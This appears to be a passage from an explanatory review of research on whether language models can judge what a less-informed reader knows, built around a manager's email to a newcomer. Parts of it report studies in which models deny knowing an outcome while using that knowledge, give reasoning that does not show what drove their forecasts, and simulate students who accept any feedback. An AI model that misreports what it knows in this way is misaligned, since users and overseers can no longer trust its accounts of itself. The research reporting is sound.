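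Without written reasoning, every model also had trouble recognising its own ignorance. In this test, the model sees an apple go into a box, then leaves the room while the others stay behind. Someone could have moved the apple, so the model should ask a teammate. Claude Opus 4.6 and several other recent models chose correctly half the time, no better than chance. When the models could reason in writing first, the best were nearly perfect on all the tasks. Ten people recruited through AI alignment groups did well throughout, but Ackerman uses their results only to show that people can play the game.

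Ackerman also put direct questions to some of the more capable models, again without letting them reason. They named a mistaken teammate's belief correctly 99.7% of the time. A nearly identical group of models distinguished true from false beliefs only 64% of the time when they had to choose an action. This rose to 97% when Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. As with the reminder in SimpleToM, the models did far better when the prompt stated what people knew. The seven weakest models that Ackerman could still test did not improve consistently with the list, so turning knowledge into action was a separate difficulty for them.

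### From characters to readers

Each of these tests gives the model a story in which the right answer follows from what the characters could see. For example, Sam reads the label, Mark stays out of sight of the injured person, or a teammate leaves the room. The same kind of reasoning shows that Priya, who has not seen the notes, can't know which three customers are the exceptions.

The results suggest that current models will usually answer correctly when asked directly what Priya knows, but may not consider it if the manager asks only whether the email is clear. The newest models in these studies date from early 2026, and scores have generally risen with newer models, so current ones may be better at noticing such gaps unprompted. The manager could still ask the model to list what Priya has and has not seen, then include that list with the question about the email. A similar step helped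 in SimpleToM and in Ackerman's game, although neither study tested it with readers of a document.

The list would not help with "net 60", because no event in the story determines whether Priya knows the phrase. That depends on her previous job and what she has read, and even someone with the same history might know different things. The model would have to estimate how likely she is to know it. A test with one correct answer per story does not measure how good such estimates are.

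False-belief stories also include details that determine what the mistaken person will think. Sam believes the bag contains chocolate because it is labeled "chocolate". The manager's email has no detail that similarly determines what Priya will think Heron is.

One task in CogToM does concern what a reader knows, and models averaged over 70% on it. Tong and colleagues doubt that this shows theory of mind. They suspect that the models have learned from explanatory writing how authors usually treat their readers. A model with this habit might define "net 60" for Priya, but it would probably also define it for a new colleague who had spent ten years in accounts.

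## Can a model ignore what its input has told it?

Even if a model works out that Priya has never heard of Heron, the notes that explain Heron are still in its context while it answers. They may affect its judgement of the email or turn up in a reply it writes on her behalf. The most detailed evidence on how often this happens comes from Zhang's study of language models that speak for characters in games and simulations.

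The software behind such a game keeps a record of who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks. It passes the whole record to the model, which writes the lines of a character who knows less. In one scene, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. When a companion asks what they said, the character should admit to not understanding, but Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, had the character tell the companion about the mirror.

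### Telling a leak from a guess

A character might mention a warehouse by luck, since it is an obvious place to hide something. To allow for this, Zhang wrote each of 480 scenes in two versions that differ only in the secret. In one pair, Alex says something out of the character's hearing, either that the glove is in the church or that the broom is in the stairwell. A reply uses its own scene's secret if it names that object or place, and it uses the twin's secret if it names the other one. The difference between the two rates is called net use:

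> net use = % of replies using their own scene's secret − % using the twin's secret

Suppose a model answers 100 glove scenes and 100 broom scenes. The character mentions the object or place from its own scene in 140 of the 200 replies (70%) and the one from the twin scene in 10 (5%), so net use is 70 − 5 = 65 percentage points. If another model ignores the secret and always sends the companion to the church, its replies match their own scene in all the glove scenes and the twin in all the broom scenes, so its net use is 50 − 50 = 0.

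A model could also score zero if its characters never passed on anything. The study therefore included versions in which the character could hear or understand the speech, and measured how often the replies used it. This rate, called permitted use, should be high. A simulated Priya who could not say which day she takes over the accounts would not help the manager, even if she never revealed that Heron is about billing.

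A simple program scored the replies by searching them for 12 objects, 12 places and their synonyms. Its scores matched those of human annotators on 773 of the 782 replies checked.

### Most open models give the secret away

The main experiments used 11 open models with up to 40 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). When the record listed the languages a character knew and the speech was in a different one, net use averaged 66.7 points. When the record marked English speech as inaudible to the character, it averaged 72.2. Net use was above 45 points for every model in both cases. When noise replaced the speech, only 0.3% of replies matched the secret by chance.

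Misreading the record explains little of this. In a separate step, Zhang showed each model the same record and asked whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For foreign speech, 10 of the 11 models were right at least 87% of the time, and net use was still 68.4 points in the scenes they got right. Two models often misjudged what a character could hear, which explains part of their leaks of unheard speech. One reply contained both the right answer and the leak: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." This gap between judging correctly what a character understands and replying accordingly resembles the one in SimpleToM.

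The companion could get the secret without asking for it. Net use was 81.7 points when the companion asked what the others had said, 52.7 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50.1 when the companion asked what to do next.

The secrets also affected what characters did. Four of the models had to choose which of two places a character would search, and they chose the first place 49 to 63 percentage points more often when the secret named it than when the secret named the second. Similarly, the notes about Heron could affect a model's verdict on the email without appearing in its answer.

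Characters also used other kinds of information they should not have had. In a second set of scenes, with invented characters and shorter prompts, net use was 60.6 points for actions a character could not see and 72.0 for other people's private messages. Larger models were no less prone to this within the range tested. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use for foreign speech rose from 13.9 points in the model with 0.8 billion parameters to 82.7 in the one with 9 billion.

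Zhang suggests that these models learned the habit from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and describes things the characters fail to notice. A model that continues a scene from this all-seeing view would put the secret into the dialogue. In support of this idea, the models leaked almost as much when they wrote the character's line as the author of the scene (76 and 81 points) as when they played the character (82 and 87). But the study did not examine what happens inside the models, so the explanation remains a guess.

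### Proprietary models and the layout of the prompt

The study also covered six proprietary models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger open model. These are their net use scores, in points:

| Model | Foreign speech | Unheard speech | Unheard speech, shorter prompt | Shorter prompt with four changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
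| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 | 67.2 |

All the proprietary models except Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely leaked in the main scenes. All six used permitted content in about 99% of replies, so the low leak rates did not come from refusing to talk. A model can therefore learn to do this task.

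Claude Sonnet 5.5 did much better when it reasoned for longer. The proprietary models ran at the lowest reasoning setting available. In one extra run with high reasoning effort, Sonnet's net use for foreign speech fell from 26.0 points to 3.0, and its permitted use stayed at 100%. No other proprietary model was rerun this way, but the scores in the table may overstate how much these models leak when they have time to reason. On the other hand, the proprietary models answered only the direct question about what was said, in short scenes with one secret each. A morning's conversation about Heron contains many facts that Priya lacks, and nothing in it marks them as hidden from her.

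The last two columns show how much good behaviour depended on the prompt's format. The shorter prompt described one event and briefly described the character. Zhang then replaced four parts of it with the versions from the longer prompt: the general instructions, the character description, the record's layout and the companion's question. The character still could not hear the speech, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5.5 began to leak it.

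A single change to the prompt sharply increased two open models' use of speech the character hadn't heard. Gemma-4-31B never leaked this speech in the shorter prompt, but a different layout for the record raised its net use from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 in a fresh set of scenes. For Qwen3.8-27B, changing the description of the character raised net use from 9 to 68 points, while the layout change had a much smaller effect. Testing a model with one tidy prompt therefore doesn't show that it will behave as well when the same facts are presented as meeting notes and forwarded emails.

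### Rules, reasoning and lists

An obvious remedy is to tell the model what the character doesn't know. Adding a sentence saying that the character does not speak the language cut net use by 32.7 points on average across the open models, but only three of the 11 models fell below 20 points. A more general rule, that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand, cut net use by about 20 points from a level above 80. It also lowered permitted use by 9 points, because some characters stopped reporting things they were allowed to know.

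Extra reasoning helped the open models much less than it helped Claude Sonnet 5.5. Across seven open models, it made no clear difference to leaks of foreign speech and reduced leaks of unheard speech by 8.5 points. Nearly all of that reduction came from Qwen3.8-27B, whose leaks fell from 73 to 18 points while its permitted use rose from 61% to 100%. GLM-4.7-Flash's leaks of foreign speech rose from 63 to 89 points. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that two people were gossiping in a language the character did not understand, but still gave the wallet's location in its reply.

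A third approach is to have the model list what the character can perceive and understand, then answer from the list. This reduced net use by 64.7% on average and lowered permitted use by only about 2 points. Its success depended on the accuracy of the list. Four models wrote accurate lists and then leaked almost nothing, but GLM-4.7-Flash included the secret in 91% of its lists for foreign speech, and six models listed unheard speech as heard in 39% to 93% of cases. Anyone who uses this method therefore has to read the list before relying on the answer.

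### Taking the secret out of the input

The remaining remedies change what the model receives. Zhang compared them, along with a written rule, on six open models and four kinds of secret: unheard speech, foreign speech, unseen actions and private messages. These are averages over the four kinds:

| What the model worked from | Net use of secrets (points) | Permitted use (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full record | 48 | 89 |
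| The full record and a written rule | 31 | 96 |
| The model's own filtered version of the record | 19 | 73 |
| The record without the hidden event | 0 | 87 |
| The event as the character perceived it | 0 | 87 |

Models that filtered the record themselves often removed the wrong things. Leaks of unheard speech fell only from 57 points to 48. The models almost stopped leaks of private messages, but use of permitted information fell from 94% to 53%, so characters often could not report messages they had received. Qwen3.8-27B reduced one scene to "Casey says something in Japanese" even for a character who spoke Japanese.

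When the software did the filtering, the leaks stopped and permitted use hardly changed. The last two rows of the table look the same but differ in what else the character could report. Someone who can't see what Alex is holding may still see Alex put something away. When the software deleted the whole event, characters mentioned that visible part in only 32% of replies. When it replaced the event with what they would have noticed, they always mentioned it.

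The same distinction applies when the manager starts a new chat. Pasting in only the email is like deleting the whole event, because it leaves out both the notes and whatever Priya has picked up since Monday. She may have heard someone mention Heron in a meeting, for example, and gathered only that it was running late. To match what she knows, the manager could add that remark and anything else she has seen or heard.

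Filtering is harder for a manager than in a game. The game's software recorded exactly what each character could perceive, and filtering works only if that record is correct. The manager has to remember or guess what Priya has seen. Filtering also doesn't help with "net 60", because the model learned the term in training.

### Partners who see less

Several other experiments use pictures instead of written secrets. They adapt Keysar's shelf experiments, in which a person sometimes reached for a candle that the speaker could not see. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a picture of blocks on a table, where a screen hides one block from a "director" on the far side. When the director asks for the largest block, the model should choose the largest one the director can see.

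Answering without written reasoning, nine leading models were right 71.3% of the time about which blocks the director could see. They chose the right block to move only 12.0% of the time, and in 77.8% of trials they chose the one hidden from the director. Seven never chose the right block, while Gemini 3.0 Pro chose it in all twelve scenes. Adding a question to the prompt about what the director could see, just before the question about which block to move, raised the average rate of correct choices to 59.3%.

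A later experiment found the opposite effect. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used 160 scenes and compared prompts that differed only in whether they asked what the director could see. Without that question, five of six GPT models chose the hidden block in at most 7% of replies. Adding the question made all six choose the hidden block more often, by 12 to 88 percentage points, even though they mostly answered the question correctly.

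The wording of the request seems to explain this. The prompt ended by asking which block the model would move. When an earlier question had asked about the director's view, the models tended to read this final one as asking about their own. In three of the GPT models, the effect almost disappeared when the final question asked which block the director meant. It also nearly disappeared when the prompt said that the director did not know about the hidden blocks and could refer only to visible ones.

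These results complicate the advice to ask a model what Priya has seen before asking about the email. Guo and colleagues found that asking for the director's view did far more harm than stating it. Their result involved blocks on a table and may not apply to an email about billing, but the manager can easily avoid the risk. It would be safer to list what Priya has seen, say that she knows nothing else about the project, and ask what she will take "the three exceptions" to mean, rather than ask "Is this clear?", which doesn't specify whose view the model should take.

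In the director tasks, the model interprets what someone else says. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026) reversed the roles, so that a model described an object in a photograph and people tried to click on it. A red box marked the object for the model but not for the listeners. One version of the model described a bowl of sauce and added that a red box highlighted it, which is a very simple leak. Listeners found the right object 75.2% of the time from the original model's descriptions and 92.5% of the time from descriptions by people, even though the model's descriptions were longer, averaging 15.4 words compared with 3.4. This was a small model first released in 2024, and many of its failures were unrelated to the box.

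### The same text with and without the notes

No published experiment seems to test the manager's case directly, though a few studies come close. A direct test would have a model judge or revise the same document with and without background notes, and would compare the results with what newcomers understood.

In Song's experiment on finding planted errors, some fresh sessions received both the finished text and the prompt that had produced it. They scored 23.8%, compared with 28.6% for sessions given only the text, and caught 14% of the errors that could mislead a reader, compared with 19%. Both differences suggest that background makes a reviewer worse, but the first falls just short of statistical significance and the second wasn't tested for it. A prompt also provides much less background than a morning's notes.

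Better evidence comes from conversations between two people with different maps. One describes a route and the other tries to draw it, but some landmarks appear on only one map, or twice on one and once on the other. "The parked van" may therefore mean one van to the speaker and another to the listener. In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) asked models whether the two people understood such phrases the same way. The study covered about 13,000 phrases from 128 recorded conversations, and the models received either the transcript alone or the transcript and both maps.

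Given only the transcript, Qwen3-VL-8B caught 67.7% of the cases where the two people did not share an understanding, but it caught 51.8% when it was also given the maps. Written descriptions of the maps had much the same effect as pictures. The model seemed to treat a landmark's presence on the maps as a sign that the two people had agreed on it. A model with the notes about Heron could make the same mistake.

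However, the maps raised the model's overall accuracy from 61.4% to 73.7%, because without them it often failed to recognise that people did understand each other. In most of the cases it missed only with the maps, the listener had not yet worked out what a phrase meant. It was already poor at detecting outright misunderstandings, and the maps made no clear difference. All five models in the study were small and answered yes or no without reasoning first. Three of the other four also said "yes" more often with the maps, but one said it less often.

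*From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) used the same conversations and included a larger model, GPT-5. Given only the speaker's map, GPT-5 detected phrases that could refer to two landmarks with an F1 score of 93.6%. Given both maps, it scored 69 points lower. The comparison is limited because the task also changed, from judging whether a phrase was ambiguous to the harder task of judging whether the two people meant the same landmark.

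They also tried a method that a manager could copy. A model interpreted each phrase twice, once seeing only the speaker's map and once seeing only the listener's, and a difference between the two interpretations counted as a warning. This method gave a warning before all 13 misunderstandings that the people later sorted out. When shown both maps together, Gemma-4-31B had caught only five of them, although GPT-5 had caught 12. The measure did not penalise false alarms, so a method that gave a warning every time would also have scored 13. For the email, the manager could ask one instance with the notes and another without them which customers Priya must leave alone, then compare the answers.

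To revise a text for outsiders, a model must notice which terms they won't know. In *Bridging Context Gaps* (2024), models added explanations to excerpts from recorded conversations so that people who had not been there could follow them. Human evaluators gave 433 responses, of which 128 identified a term that needed explaining, such as a local abbreviation or the name of another participant. The models had successfully explained the term in only 55 of those 128 cases. Evaluators found the correct explanations helpful. These models are now old, and the figures don't show whether having the whole conversation in the input made the models more likely to overlook a term.

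Removing the background creates a different risk. A fresh instance may fill a gap without noticing it. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested models on words that a document defines in its own way, as contracts often do. On one set of artificial questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 97% correctly with the document's definition and 70% without it. A fresh instance reading the manager's email might assume that "exceptions" are customers who pay late, and report that the message makes sense. The manager would discover the mistake only by asking the instance what it thought the word meant.

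## Can a model set aside what it learned in training?

A new chat does not remove the model's knowledge of "net 60", so the manager can only ask it to read the email as someone who has never seen the phrase. If the model then calls the phrase confusing, it may have worked out how the email looks to Priya, or it may be giving the answer the request suggests. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need a task in which the knowledge improves the model's answer whether or not the model reports having it.

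Forecasting events that have already happened requires a model to set aside what it learned about them in training. Li and colleagues told models to ignore everything after 2022 and measured how much knowledge from after that year still improved the models' forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast

The study used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened:

> Brier score = (p − y)²

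Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by 1 January 2024. They did not, so a forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, and a forecast of 4% scores 0.0016. If there had been a ceasefire, the 20% forecast would have scored (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

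One good score is weak evidence that a model used knowledge of the outcome, because a sensible person in 2022 might also have thought a ceasefire unlikely. Such knowledge can be detected only by averaging scores over many questions.

### Forecasting events the model has read about

Li and colleagues gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts. The models' training cutoffs, the dates at which their training data ends, ranged from April 2024 to January 2025. The answers to 201 questions came before the earliest cutoff, so any of the models might have read them. The answers to the other 276 came after the latest cutoff, so none of the models could have read them.

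Telling models to use only knowledge from before 2023 made their forecasts of the earlier events worse, as intended, but on average it closed only 48% of the gap between the two sets of questions. For example, if a model normally scores 0.10 on events it has read about and 0.20 on events it could not know, an instruction that worked perfectly would worsen the first score to 0.20. Closing 48% of the gap would worsen it only to 0.148.

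The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress because these events appear so often in the training data. If the same holds for vocabulary, which they did not test, a common business phrase like "net 60" would be harder for a model to set aside than an obscure one.

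The models did not come close to forecasting as if they lacked the knowledge, with or without reasoning. With the instruction in place, the remaining gap was 0.086 for three models that Li and colleagues class as reasoning models and 0.064 for the other six. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. The comparison between the groups is shaky because the other six include two open models that OpenAI also trained to reason.

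The written reasoning gave almost no sign of this. GPT-4o checked it for references to anything after the cutoff and found none in about 98% of cases for both groups. People who checked a sample of 36 agreed with GPT-4o 94% of the time. A few leaks were obvious. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited votes held that year in the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments. The ceasefire question is more typical. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that lasting ceasefires within a year are fairly rare, started from 10% to 20%, and then forecast 4%. The reasoning doesn't show whether knowledge of the outcome lowered the forecast.

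### Were the later questions simply harder?

Early forecasts by Metaculus users suggest that the later events were not harder to predict, so difficulty probably does not explain the models' worse scores on them. The users scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, a much smaller difference than the models showed.

Li and colleagues also gave the same questions about the last three months of 2024 to two models with different cutoffs. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered that period, while GPT-5.1's stopped in September. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On events that neither model could have known about, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, so its lead did not come from being a better forecaster in general. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek.

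DeepSeek's training data also included more recent background on each event, which would help even a forecaster who did not know the result, so the comparison can't separate memory of an outcome from memory of the weeks before it. This distinction hardly matters for testing the instruction, though, because the models were told to ignore everything after 2022, and using news from November 2024 breaks that rule as much as using the outcome does.

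In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) report leaks that appear much smaller. They split each model's explanation of its forecast into separate claims, estimated how much each claim had moved the forecast, and checked when it became public. When the models were given only a date instruction, later information made up 5.2% of the reasoning that drove the forecast for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On questions where the models could not have learned the outcome in training, the figures were 0.6% or lower. This is good evidence that newer models seldom argue openly from later information. But the method examines only what a model writes down, and Li and colleagues found the advantage in forecasts whose written reasoning showed no leaks.

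### Denying knowledge while using it

A newer experiment measures both things at once. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on American share prices, economic statistics and interest-rate decisions. The models predicted each figure by choosing from a list, usually of four values. Each value appeared twice, once with a statement that the model already knew the outcome and once with a statement that it did not. A second version of the prompt also told the model to assume it was the end of the month before and to answer as it would have then.

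These are the results without and with the assumed date, as percentages:

| Model | Claimed to know | Chose the right value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 39 → 1 | 76 → 75 |
| GPT-4o | 33 → 4 | 43 → 44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 → 0 | 41 → 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 → 46 | 44 → 43 |

The assumed date almost eliminated claims of knowledge in three of the models but made no real difference to their accuracy (guessing would give about 27%). In DeepSeek-V3.2, it increased the claims. When GPT-5 was asked, as of December 2020, to predict Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, its response disclaimed knowledge of the outcome but selected $55.51, which was correct to the cent.

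Luck can't explain this across the whole test. With the assumed date, GPT-5 chose correctly 83% of the time for periods its training covered and 39% for later ones. The format may exaggerate the problem, since a model that could not recall a price might still recognise it in a list. Still, the models' denials did not reliably show what affected their answers, as with Lee and colleagues' simulated survey respondents.

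### When an instruction does work

Other experiments show that models can often set knowledge aside, at least when they are asked about it directly. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told three models to act as if their training had ended at an earlier date. On questions about plain facts, such as who the American president is, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time.

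They also tested words that had changed their meaning, which is the closest of these experiments to "net 60". For example, a model with an assumed cutoff of around 2010 should define "TikTok" as a ticking sound. The success rate was about 70%, but the measure was generous because they counted any shift in the definition towards the older meaning as a success.

The models did far worse when the information they were supposed to ignore affected the answer indirectly, succeeding on only 19.2% of such questions. For example, a model with no information from after 2018 should answer 2020 when asked which year the Tokyo Olympics would take place. The Games were held in 2021 because of the pandemic, which the question does not mention.

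Reasoning models did much better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' result, perhaps because the tasks differ. Reasoning carefully from the four-year cycle of the Olympics leads to 2020. No such calculation gives the right probability of a ceasefire, so a model can reason its way to almost any number, and knowledge of the outcome can influence which one it picks.

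A better prompt also helps. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models state their assumed cutoff in a sentence, then recall relevant facts with their dates before answering. On a filtered set of the indirect questions, where baseline scores were higher, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 39.0% to 58.6%. Simply telling GPT-4o to think step by step halved its score to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that open-ended reasoning leads models to recall facts from after the cutoff.

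Llama was also asked whether certain wars, battles and other events had ever happened, with an assumed cutoff before each one. The combined prompt raised correct denials from 72.0% to 89.5%, but Qian and colleagues found this kind of evidence unreliable. For the manager, asking what "net 60" would mean to a newcomer resembles the direct questions. Asking whether the whole email is clear resembles the Olympics question, because the model's knowledge of the phrase can affect its answer even if the phrase never comes up.

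Nearly all the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. The proprietary models in Zhang's role-play study, which are newer, rarely used secrets from their input. Current models may also have become better at setting aside trained knowledge, but no result here shows this.

### Early experiments with children and experts

Researchers first asked whether a role prompt could change a model's abilities at all. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, had models answer as people of different ages and professions. In one task, Vicuna-13B, a small open model, chose repeatedly between two options with different average payouts. Its earnings rose with the age of the person it played, up to age 20. It also did better on exam questions when it played an expert in the subject than when it played an expert in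 a different subject.

A role prompt can make a model's output less informative. The largest effect came when ChatGPT described 196 kinds of car in the voices of people of different ages, and an image-recognition program tried to match the descriptions to photographs. The program succeeded about 4% of the time with descriptions from a simulated two-year-old and 54.9% of the time with those from a simulated 20-year-old.

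No real children took part for comparison, so the results don't show whether the model becomes less informative in the right way. Some of the differences also followed stereotypes. ChatGPT's descriptions of both cars and birds were more useful when it posed as a white person than as a black person. A prompt that describes Priya by her background could bring in similar assumptions about what she understands.

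Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, compared simulated children with what psychologists know about real ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced 1,296 conversations between a parent and a child aged one to six, based on two stories. In one story, Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is out. When asked where Maxi will look for it, real children usually start to answer correctly, that he will look in the cupboard, at about four. Older simulated children gave longer replies and were generally correct more often, so Milička and colleagues concluded that the models could play down their abilities.

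However, GPT-4 often gave the right answer to this story even when simulating a one-year-old. One simulated toddler replied "Cup-cup! Choco!", baby talk for the correct answer, the cupboard. A simulated two-year-old also named the cupboard, and the model added a note that a child of that age may not yet understand that other people have different beliefs. The model could describe this limitation and imitate a toddler's speech, but its answers still reflected its own ability to solve the problem.

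### Simulated people who are too accurate

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, had already noticed something similar in simulated adults. They tried to reproduce four well-known experiments by having models play participants with different names. Three replications worked reasonably well, including a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience study. In the fourth, participants estimated quantities that few people know exactly, such as the melting point of aluminium. Real people's estimates vary widely, but most of the people simulated by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and one slightly older model gave the exact answer (660°C for aluminium).

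Aher and colleagues call this hyper-accuracy distortion. Earlier models showed less of it, and the researchers suspect that training models to be truthful and helpful made it worse. Their prompts never said that the participants were ignorant, so the distortion shows what models assumed about people by default, not a failure to follow instructions. They also asked GPT-4 for a story in which a five-year-old called Alice estimates how long a trip to the moon would take. In the story, Alice divided 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour and got 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

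A simulated reader with this flaw would make a draft look clearer than it is. If the manager asked a hundred simulated newcomers how long customers have to pay, and all of them said sixty days, they would agree because the same model produced every reply and already had the answer from its training.

### Students who learn from any feedback

Later researchers looked at what happens when a simulated person has to stay wrong during a conversation. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), Do, Sonkar and Sachan had models play students who had made a mistake in mathematics. For example, a student might work out 82 − 25 as 63 by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. A teacher then gives one of three kinds of feedback:

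- Targeted feedback explains the student's actual mistake, in this case the failure to borrow from the tens.
- Misaligned feedback explains a different mistake, which the student did not make.
- Generic feedback says only that the answer is wrong.

A student with a real misconception should benefit most from the targeted feedback. Do and colleagues measure this with the Selective Flip Score:

> score = T − (M + G) / 2

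T, M and G are the proportions of cases in which the student switches to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. If these are 80%, 20% and 10%, the score is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. A score of zero means the content of the feedback makes no difference.

Across seven models and two sets of problems, the scores were close to zero. These are results for four of the models on the arithmetic problems, with the first three columns as percentages:

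| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 68 | 59 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91 | 89 | 73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94 | 93 | 92 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96 | 94 | 93 | 0.02 |

The models that were best at solving the problems tended to be the worst at playing students. They seem to have responded to any sign of an error by solving the problem again using their own knowledge. Prompting them to consider whether the feedback was relevant hardly helped, and no model scored above 0.14. Some of the stronger models could explain the mistaken method convincingly before the feedback, but abandoned it as soon as the teacher objected.

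The simulated student usually gave a plausible account of what it had learned from the feedback, even when the feedback was about something else, so its replies rarely looked like blind agreement. A trainee teacher practising on such a student would conclude that almost any explanation works.

Two features of the design make the result less decisive. The prompt gave the model the student's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the model had to infer what the student was thinking. Do and colleagues also did not give the same feedback to real students, some of whom would surely find their slip when told the answer was wrong. Still, it is hard to believe that 93% of children with a mistaken method would correct it after being told only to try again.

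Training can change this behaviour. After training on examples of students who responded selectively, Qwen3-4B's score rose by 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and 0.25 on the other set. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 0.447 and 0.09. The examples came from another model, GPT-4o-mini, so the simulators learned to be consistent but may not have learned to be realistic.

### What a role prompt changes

If the manager asks a model to reply as Priya, its tone and vocabulary will probably change, and the simulated Priya may well say that she has never heard of "net 60". But the model still has the knowledge, unless developers have removed it through a process called unlearning. That knowledge can still make the rest of the email seem coherent, or let the simulated Priya understand a poor explanation the first time.

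A role prompt can also lower a model's performance, as it did when the model played a two-year-old describing cars and sometimes does when a model is told to answer exam questions like a weak student. But a lower score doesn't mean the model makes the mistakes a real person would. Priya might take "net 60" to be a discount, or a group of sixty customers. A model that knows the right meaning can invent such errors, but the manager can't tell from the output which of them Priya is likely to make.

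The manager should therefore add "sixty days to pay" if the simulated Priya doesn't understand "net 60". The addition is only four words and does no harm if the real Priya already knew the term. But if the simulated Priya understands everything, the manager has learned very little about whether the email is clear.

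## Can a model predict what readers will find hard?

If the manager can't rely on a simulated Priya, they could ask for something less ambitious, such as a score for how hard the email is or a list of its hardest parts. Such scores are much older than language models, and the early ones used only word and sentence length.

### Readability formulas

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, one of the best-known readability formulas, comes from a 1975 study by J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues for the US Navy. It estimates which American school grade a reader must have reached to follow a text:

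> grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The manager's sentence "Everyone else goes to net 60" has six words and nine syllables, counting "60" as "sixty". Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 6 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 4.45, so a child of nine or ten should be able to read it.

The formula doesn't depend on what the words mean. If the manager replaced "net" with an invented word of one syllable, the grade would still be 4.45. The sentence gets a harder rating if the manager explains the term. "Everyone else goes to net 60, which means they have sixty days to pay an invoice" has 16 words and 21 syllables, which gives a grade of 6.1.

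A language model can recognise "net 60" as a payment term that some people won't know, so it ought to do better. To test this, researchers need data on how hard real people found something. Exams are a convenient source of this data because many people answer the same questions.

### Rating exam questions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of questions from four sources:

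- 667 questions from the US medical licensing exams, with results from more than 300 medical students for each
- 793 questions about reading passages in Cambridge English tests
- 1,338 reading and writing questions from the SAT, an American college admission test
- 1,385 SAT maths questions

They compared the ratings with the difficulty measured on real test-takers, using Spearman's rank correlation. This puts the questions in order of difficulty twice, once by the model's ratings and once by the real results, then measures how similar the two orders are. When there are no ties, the formula is:

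> ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of questions and d is the difference between a question's two ranks. Suppose a model ranks five questions correctly, except that it swaps the two easiest with each other and the two hardest with each other. Four questions are then off by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A score of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. ρ depends only on the order of the ratings, so a model that rates every question as far easier than it is can still score 1.

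These are some of the results:

| Model | Medical | Cambridge | SAT reading | SAT maths | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
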